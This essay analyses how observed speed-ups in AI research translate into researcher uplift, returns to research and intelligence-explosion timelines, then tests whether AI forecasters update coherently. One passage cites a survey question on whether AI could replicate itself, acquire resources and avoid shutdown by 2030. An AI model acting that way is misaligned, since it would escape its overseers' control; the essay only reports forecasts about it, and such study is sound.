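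## Estimating returns to AI research from observed acceleration

If AI doubles a company's pace of progress by helping its researchers, it must more than double the researchers' speed, because their labor is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's twofold figure for Anthropic and concluded that the researchers were working perhaps ten times as fast. The argument uses a research production function, an equation for how fast technology improves given the labor and computing power used in research. The same equation contains r, the returns to research, which determines whether fully automated research would keep speeding itself up.

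### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Effective compute grows through both training compute and better software, and on a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add up. Suppose software normally supplies a share φ of the growth. If the total pace rises by a factor a while training compute grows as before, software has to advance faster by a factor of

m = 1 + (a − 1)/φ

If the pace of progress doubles, m is 2.5 if software supplies two thirds of progress and 3 if it supplies half. Cotra gives this range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

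The next step goes from software to labor. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of software progress is proportional to

labor^w · (experiment compute)^(1 − w)

with w = 1/2, so that both inputs matter equally. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. If experiment compute grows only as fast as before, labor has to rise by m^(1/w), which is the square of m. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

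Finally, ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset this, and software advanced at a steady rate. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the company doesn't hire any faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. For this reason, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

The size of that last adjustment depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose the combined research input, staff and experiment compute together, normally doubles every D months. After t months at the new pace, software is (m − 1)·t months ahead of its old schedule. The ideas still available are as hard as those the company would normally have faced that much later, with a larger input. The required uplift is therefore

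u = [m · 2^((m − 1)·t/D)]^(1/w)

With m = 2.5, D = 12 and t = 3, software is 4.5 months ahead of its normal pace, and the combined input must be 2.5·1.30 ≈ 3.24 times its normal level. Squaring that gives a labor uplift of 10.5. Cotra's figure is therefore about right if the faster pace has lasted three months and research input normally doubles every year.

### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from that base case and changes one number at a time.

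| Change to the base case | Labor uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 |
| Total pace of 1.3 times the old one | 2.5 |
| Total pace of 3 times the old one | 45 |
| Software supplies half of progress | 18 |
| Software supplies 40% of progress | 29 |
| Labor's weight is two thirds | 5.8 |
| Labor's weight is one third | 34 |
| Faster pace has only just begun | 6.3 |
| Faster pace has lasted a year | 50 |

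The required uplift depends most on the measured pace, and varies by a factor of 18 across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 alone. Estimates of the share due to software also vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that growing compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had, which would put software's share below one half and the required uplift well above 10.

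Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models give them an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. But Anthropic's index grew at 1.9 times its old rate for a whole year. If software had advanced at 2.5 times its old pace throughout that year, the required uplift would be 50, and 12 would fit only if labor's weight were about 0.8. The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore supports one combination of assumptions about duration and weight, but a different combination would fit just as well.

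Staff may also mean something different by "uplift" than Cotra does. In Cotra's sense, a tenfold uplift means that every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many people. Someone who uses AI to run many side projects they would otherwise have skipped could report a large uplift without getting ten times as much valuable work done.

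The calculation assumes that AI labor caused the speed-up. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) proposes that large-scale reasoning training caused it instead. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier speed-up, a 90% acceleration, to April 2024. Coding agents were too weak at that time to have caused it. Anthropic may have made the same one-time change later.

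This explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with the staff's reports. With equal weights, a real uplift of 12 would initially make software advance 3.5 times as fast, even without any new training method. Either the staff exaggerate greatly, or labor matters much less than Cotra assumes, or AI has contributed a lot. METR favors the last explanation.

### The returns to research

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how the gain from extra research effort compares with the growing difficulty of ideas. The standard law is

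dA/dt = c·A^(1 − β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is research labor and c is a constant. Doubling the labor multiplies the percentage growth rate of A by 2^λ. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate is divided by 2^β if labor stays the same.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the law becomes

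dA/dt = c·A^(1 + ε), with ε = λ − β

The returns to research are r = λ/β, so ε is positive exactly when r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the same exponent and points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, because nothing in the equation makes each AI researcher smarter.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is 1.386. It builds on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's November 2025 estimates of r, and cites a 90% interval for r from 0.727 to 2.094.

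Under this law, each doubling of A takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. The table uses a first doubling time of 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues do, and keeps β at 1.01.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 1.21 | 98 months |
| 1 | 1 | 41 months |
| 1.386 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 2.094 | 0.46 | 8 months |

When r is 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, progress continues but slows down. Above 1, A becomes infinite after a finite time, which is 19 months for the central values. Chan and colleagues interpret that date as the point where the model breaks down.

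A λ of 1.40 is unusual. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r still 1.386, β would be 0.72, ε would be 0.28, and A would become infinite after 26 months instead of 19. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and ε determines how sharply. Tadepalli's closest equivalent to r, the returns to efficiency, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both intervals include values well below 1 and values above 2.

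### What one speed-up says about r

Researchers can estimate r from the period before AI contributed, when software advanced steadily. Steady progress means that growing research input exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas. If the combined input doubled every D months and software every d months, then β = d/D in Cotra's version of the equation. With experiment compute fixed, λ is labor's weight w, so

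r = w·D/d

In the base case, w is 1/2 and D is 12 months, so r is 6/d. If software normally improves threefold a year, d is 7.6 months and r is 0.79, so automated research would slow down. If software improves tenfold a year, d is 3.6 months and r is 1.66, so automated research would speed up.

The formula for the labor uplift doesn't contain d, so Cotra's inference gives the same 10.5 in both cases. A single observed speed-up, even an exact one, is therefore compatible with r above or below 1. d is also one of the hardest numbers to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost an order of magnitude. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve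 45% of the uncertainty about a software-driven explosion, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

A second measurement, taken later, would help more. Suppose software normally improves threefold a year and keeps advancing at 2.5 times that pace for another six months. It then makes nine months' more progress than it normally would, or 1.19 extra doublings. If the labor uplift had to triple to hold that pace, which is 1.58 doublings, then r, the returns to research, is 1.19/1.58, or 0.75. If the uplift only had to rise by 80%, r is 1.4. Staff reports of the uplift could be good enough even if they are too high, because the error cancels out if they exaggerate by the same factor both times.

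Even if r is below 1, progress can accelerate for a while as AI takes over more research tasks. A further speed-up in 2027 would therefore not prove that r is above 1.

### When improvements arrive at random

The law above treats progress as smooth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead models it as separate improvements that arrive at random. Each one multiplies A by 1 + h, and the average wait for the next is proportional to A^(−ε). The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model gives a distribution of dates instead of a single one. With the central values and improvements of 1% each, 90% of the probability lies between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles A, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

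In the smooth version, a tenfold uncertainty in ε makes the wait until A becomes infinite uncertain by a factor of ten. The wait is 1/(ε·g), where g is the current growth rate, 0.154 per month for a doubling time of 4.5 months. This gives 17 months if ε is 0.39, 14 years if it is 0.039 and 139 years if it is 0.0039.

If ε is uniformly distributed near zero, it is a tenth as likely to fall between 0.0039 and 0.039 as between 0.039 and 0.39. But the average wait for the explosion is ten times as long in the lower range, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean wait. There are infinitely many such ranges above zero, each a tenth as wide as the one before, so the mean wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen if ε is positive.

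The median is still finite. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal prior to the interval for r, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. They present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. A forecaster with a prior like this should report medians and tail probabilities, because an average over simulated runs would mostly reflect the few values of ε closest to zero.

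Li and colleagues also ask how many improvements someone would have to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. For small improvements, the number is approximately

n = (12·z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3), with ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h)

If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39·0.0953 = 0.0372, and ℓ^(−2/3) is about 9.0. The formula gives 29 improvements, close to the exact answer of 30.

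| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to see them | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Many small improvements give an earlier warning than a few large ones. Acceleration is also harder to detect when r is close to 1. If r were 1.1, the formula would require about 70 improvements of 10% instead of 29.

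These numbers are optimistic because the observer knows the starting rate and how much it would rise with each improvement, and sees every improvement as it happens. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an unknown starting rate would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. People outside a company see only a few model releases a year, each of which combines many improvements.

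### A faster fall in pretraining loss

Loss is a more direct measure of software and compute than a benchmark index. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining loss, meaning the loss before any reinforcement learning, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

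Under the scaling law for loss, loss falls at a rate equal to the product of the exponent α, the reducible loss, and the growth rate of effective compute. The reducible loss shrinks over time, so if effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall more and more slowly. An observed acceleration therefore means that either effective compute started growing faster or the exponent rose.

If effective compute explains all of the acceleration, its logarithm must have grown at least seven times as fast after the break as before. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe. An earlier rate of 1.5-fold a year would require 17-fold growth now, which is much more plausible. The record suggests that growth was slow before the break. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure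 of Intelligence* (2026) points out, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, known as Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use the compute it had accumulated. On this account, ordinary human research produced the gains, and the steep slope is a delayed catch-up. The rate of fall should then drop back once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, this explanation will look much weaker.

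Raising the exponent α from 0.15 to 0.20 means that halving the removable loss takes 32 times the compute instead of about a hundred times. An exponent seven times as large is not credible, but a small increase can produce a large one-time drop in the removable loss. If an old recipe with exponent 0.15 and a new one with exponent 0.20 perform equally well at some small scale, switching to the new recipe at 10,000 times that scale cuts the removable loss by 37%.

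A plot of loss against release date can't separate the two explanations, because it shows neither the compute nor the recipe behind each model. Training models with both recipes at several scales, and comparing how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss, would separate them. If the new recipe is a fixed multiplier, it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If it has the higher exponent in the example, the factor is 4.6 at 100 times the small scale and 22 at 10,000 times.

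Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains depend on scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 in which the gains grew with model size. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, uses effective compute but lists its failure to capture such differences as a limitation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at small scale. Better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is below Epoch AI's range. Gains that grow with scale could explain part of the gap, as could private methods that Patel and Han couldn't test.

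With the base case's weights, a rate of 1.9-fold a year implies an r of 0.46. If frontier software has advanced faster mainly because companies kept training larger models, part of that progress would disappear once compute stopped growing, so an r estimated from the frontier would be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

The break could also be partly an artifact. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer in 2024, with GPT-4o, so that change can't explain a break in 2026 even if the scores don't correct for it.

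Even an exact loss record would miss much of what determines capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the 15 points a year that the AI Futures Model assumed in August, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

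The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while composite capability indices stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from a METR research note of December 5 that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone tests this, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss shouldn't be treated as a sevenfold software speed-up in Cotra's calculation.

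### Whether experiment compute limits the feedback

The case for a compute bottleneck is that AI researchers can have ideas faster but can't run more experiments on the same chips. Cotra's Cobb–Douglas equation has no limit of this kind, since enough labor can produce any rate of progress. A more general equation adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. Cobb–Douglas is the case σ = 1. When σ is below 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, even unlimited labor can raise the rate of progress only by a factor of

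2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The base case needed a combined research input 3.24 times the normal level. The table shows the labor uplift that this would require.

| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed-up | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 | impossible |

The observed speed-up is therefore evidence against a severe bottleneck. If labor made software advance 2.5 times as fast for three months, σ must be above about 0.63. But if extra compute for experiments drove the acceleration, the speed-up doesn't set this lower bound on σ. A milder bottleneck remains possible. With σ at 0.7, the maximum speed-up is only about 55% above the level already reached, and that margin would soon disappear as ideas get harder to find.

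Direct estimates of σ conflict. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted equations of this kind to data on staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic version, labor could easily replace compute. In a version where experiments must grow with the largest models, labor and compute were complements, and extra labor without more compute achieved little. Tadepalli's estimate that an explosion occurs in 49% of draws doesn't resolve this conflict, because his model leaves out compute for experiments.

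The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency gains apply fully to experiments, the number of experiments a fixed set of chips can run grows along with AI labor. The weight w then drops out of the formula for r, leaving r = D/d. With threefold software progress a year, r rises from 0.79 to 1.59. AI with better research taste could also choose more informative experiments.

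This reply holds only to the extent that small experiments predict results in large models. If an algorithm's advantage changes with scale, researchers have to test it near the frontier, where each experiment is expensive. The evidence that gains grow with scale therefore strengthens the case for a bottleneck, although it doesn't show how many large tests a company needs.

Time can limit growth even when compute doesn't. Ord shows that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, meaning the time needed for one pass through the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. Training runs take months, and an AI can't help with research until the company has trained and deployed it. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, growth never becomes infinite, but in the long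 run the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. This is still much faster than exponential growth, so a forecaster could reject a singularity and still expect explosive growth.

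## Whether forecasters update as their conditional forecasts said

A conditional forecast reveals someone's growth parameters only if it describes how they would update. Testing this directly requires asking the same person before and after the event, which surveys of AI forecasters have rarely done. Two easier tests check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other.

### Two tests of coherence

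The first test applies to forecasts made at the same time. The forecast if an event happens and the forecast if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the unconditional forecast.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied this test in a 2023 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Participants gave the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the probability of some earlier event, and the probability of catastrophe if that event happened. These three answers imply a fourth, the probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen. The researchers asked people to correct any answers that made the fourth negative, and dropped only 6 of 647 sets for this reason. They dropped seven more in which the fourth was exactly 0% or 100%. This check is lenient because it accepts any value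 between 0% and 100%.

A group's medians can fail the first test even if every member passes it. Suppose three people each give X a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | Y if X happens | Y if X doesn't happen | Y overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The median forecast is 10% if X happens and 10% if it doesn't, but 50% overall. Averages can mislead in a similar way, so McCaslin and colleagues calculate how informative a question is for each person before averaging.

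The second test applies over time. If p is a forecaster's probability for some event, then

E[p later] = p now

Someone who expects, on average, to raise a forecast later should raise it now. One skeptic in the 2023 study noticed this during a call. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, but thought there was about a 50% chance that they would change their mind in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that their forecast was too low and raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, though they admitted they had little reason to.

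Because a probability can't fall below zero, the second test also limits how likely a large rise can be. A coherent forecaster now at 15% can't give more than a 50% chance that their forecast will ever reach 30%.

### Why a median date can drift

The second test applies to probabilities and means, but not to medians. Suppose a milestone requires two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The total then has a mean of 8 years and a median of 10. The table shows the forecast for the total once the first step is complete.

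| Length of first step | Mean total | Median total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 9 years | 13 years | 11 years |

The three means average to 8, as they should. The median falls by six or seven years in two cases and rises by one in the third, so a coherent forecaster would expect the median to fall. Even if the first step takes its median time of 2 years, the median total falls from 10 years to 4.

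Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point in Redwood Research's 2026 post on easily checked software tasks. His timelines would have shortened even if superexponential growth had begun exactly when he expected, because much of the expected wait came from the chance that various things would go slowly. The same skew toward late dates makes gaps between median dates misleading. His median dates for two milestones were about 3.5 years apart, but he expected the second to follow the first by only about 1.75 years if the first came before 2035.

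If a breakthrough has the same small chance of happening each year, a rational forecaster's median date for it moves a year later with every year it fails to arrive. A series of revisions in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is irrational.

### Studies of belief updating

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, with a median of 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group. The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

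An earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

These studies show how little people responded to arguments. The 2023 study set up a test of whether they respond to events as they said they would. One of its most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If so, the concerned group's median would rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.25%.

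The concerned group gave this finding a median probability of 25%, and the skeptics gave it 1%. Each group therefore expects the other to be surprised. If the concerned group's probability is right, the skeptics should expect to learn about 120 times as much from the question as their own estimates imply. McCaslin and colleagues also plan to check in 2030 whether forecasters updated as they expected.

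Psychologists have made this comparison directly on other subjects. *Updating* (Zhao et al., 2012) reports three experiments in which supposing an event changed people's beliefs less than learning that it had happened. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) likewise found that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than they should.

If this also holds for AI forecasts, conditional forecasts will make people look more certain about growth than they are, as they did for the toy forecaster, who underestimated how much the evidence would change her forecast. Resurveying the participants in METR's August 2025 pilot survey would show whether people who forecast AI progress have this bias.

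### Greenblatt's two revisions

Public forecasts provide a rougher test, because forecasters see much more than one event between revisions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that very fast progress would have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then. The horizon had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but not as much as he had thought plausible. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

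The first coherence test shows what the larger revision implies about his earlier beliefs. Suppose the absence of very fast progress caused the whole drop, and let q be the probability he had given to such progress. His forecast if it had happened would then be

(0.25 − 0.15·(1 − q)) / q

This is 65% if q is 20%, but it would be 115% if q were 10%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so q must have been at least 12%. That fits his earlier view that very fast progress was "pretty plausible", so the revision passes.

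By March 2026 Greenblatt had reversed it, giving a probability of about 30% for AI R&D parity by the end of 2028. Parity is a weaker milestone than full automation. A company reaches it when it would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave full automation about 26%, an increase of 11 percentage points for the same milestone. The other four points came from switching to the easier one.

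The direction of the second revision matches what he had said in 2025. He had expected the horizon to double every 170 days over the following two years, but by his later estimate it doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and it jumped again in early 2026. Several models in a row exceeded his expectations. He also expected a large increase in training compute.

Some of the news concerned something he had not thought to make conditional forecasts about. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. No one can foresee every surprise, so even honest conditional forecasts will miss some of the reasons people later change their minds.

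We can also check whether his moves from 25% to 15% and back to 26% were erratic. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in his forecast have an expected total of p·(1 − p) by the time the question resolves, which is 0.19 for a start of 25%. His two revisions add up to 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.02, with more than half of the four years still to go.

### New data and new definitions

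In the April 2026 update he wrote with colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The forecasters gave three reasons for the shorter doubling time. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. METR's new version of its measurements showed a faster trend than the old one, and the forecasters had analyzed the existing data further. Only the first reason is the kind of event a conditional forecast could have named. The second is a change in the measuring instrument, and the third is a correction they could have made earlier. The coherence tests wrongly assume that a forecaster has already worked out everything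 the existing evidence implies.

In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The table separates the effect of this cut from that of the shorter doubling time. The calculations use constant doubling times, a starting horizon of 1.5 hours and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
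| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 48 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 57 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 |

The change in doubling time accounts for 15 to 18 of the 24 months saved and the lower requirement for the rest, depending on which is applied first. The full model includes accelerating growth, so Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved by less. Inferring a growth rate from his revised date requires first removing the effect of the new requirement, which is a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder must be.

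### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario can also be read as a conditional forecast that AI will automate coding in early 2027 if progress keeps to the pace it describes. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75% as more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

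The results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%.

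The grade for the 80% time horizon depended on the baseline. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. They also graded AI's uplift to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

These grades allow a rare comparison between a conditional forecast and a later revision. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if events continued at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. The scenario reached that stage in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. Reaching it would take 35 months at 65% of that pace, until March 2028, and 31 months at 75%, until late October 2027, about five months earlier.

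Between April and August, Kokotajlo moved his median seven or eight months earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland moved his five or six months earlier, to January 2030. Both revisions are close to what the change in pace implies. The agreement may be partly luck, because the August forecasts used new methods and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. In November, Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines again after a much more surprising result.

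### What the expert panel expected

Forecasters outside this group have mostly made the opposite error. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Benjamin Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. He reviewed five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, but in October 2026 he wrote that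 it seemed to have solved one the month before. Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The time horizon offers the clearest comparison for a growth rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's panel that ran from April 20 to May 11. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

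Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months requires 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That is the long-run historical rate, although growth had been much faster since 2024. A doubling time of 4 months would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 would take only 1.2 doublings, or one every 39 months. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no individual expert expected such a sharp slowdown. The panel would have to publish each expert's answers to both questions to settle this.

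The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by importance. Among the 264 participants who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Without conditional forecasts from 2025, nobody can tell whether these people updated too little or never considered short-term progress strong evidence about 2040.

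### Why errors repeat

Repeated errors in one direction could come from a prior that is too narrow, from the wrong growth curve, or from bad luck that affects many forecasts at once. The toy model shows how to distinguish the first two. Suppose a forecaster expects 3 doublings a year, but growth starts at 4. The table shows how far her forecast falls short each year if she updates correctly given her own assumptions. The narrow prior has a variance of 0.05 instead of 1, and in the accelerating case annual growth rises by one doubling each year. For simplicity, the yearly gains have no random variation.

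| Prior and actual growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, steady growth | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Narrow prior, steady growth | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Original prior, accelerating growth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A forecaster's errors shrink slowly if the prior is narrow but grow if the curve is wrong, even with a wide prior on the rate. Real records are too short and noisy to show this pattern clearly, but they contain some clues.

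Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the S-shaped curve that relates capability to scores, going from 2% to 4% takes almost as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and three and a half times as much as going from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

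Correlated luck is a better excuse for older forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in its 2022 tournament gave these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
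| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four about a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models raise all four results together. If the outcomes were as closely linked as these probabilities allow, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The four results are therefore closer to one surprise than to four, and one event with an 8.6% chance is not strong evidence of a bad prior. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

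Luck is a weaker explanation for the errors in the panel's more recent forecasts, because the faster trend was already visible. In a survey that ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the score is noisy. Four months later, the panel's time-horizon forecasts still implied the old seven-month doubling time.

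Both recent misses are consistent with a belief that growth would return to its earlier rate. A narrow prior centered on that rate would produce the same forecasts, and two surveys are too few to tell whether the errors are shrinking. Asking panelists in advance what they would predict after another year of fast growth would help distinguish these explanations. Panelists with narrow priors would say they expected to change their forecasts little, while those who expected a reversion would have to say how many years of fast growth would change their minds.
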